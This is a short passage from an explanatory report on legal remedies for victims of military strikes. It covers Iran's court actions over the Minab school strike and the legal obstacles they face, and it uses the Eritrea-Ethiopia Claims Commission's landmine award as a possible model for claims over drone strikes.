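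Families may learn more by going to court, if a court will hear them. Iran has begun proceedings in the United States and four European countries, according to Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of an Iranian state broadcaster's report. The likely obstacles are state immunity in Europe and, in the United States, the combat exclusion applied in *Koohi v. United States*.

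Two governments can set up a claims commission after a war. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* describes how the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission awarded Ethiopia $1.5 million for deaths and injuries from landmines. The commission held Eritrea responsible even though the mines had kept working without human oversight. A similar body could hear claims over drone strikes, but the state that launched the drones would first have to agree to set it up.
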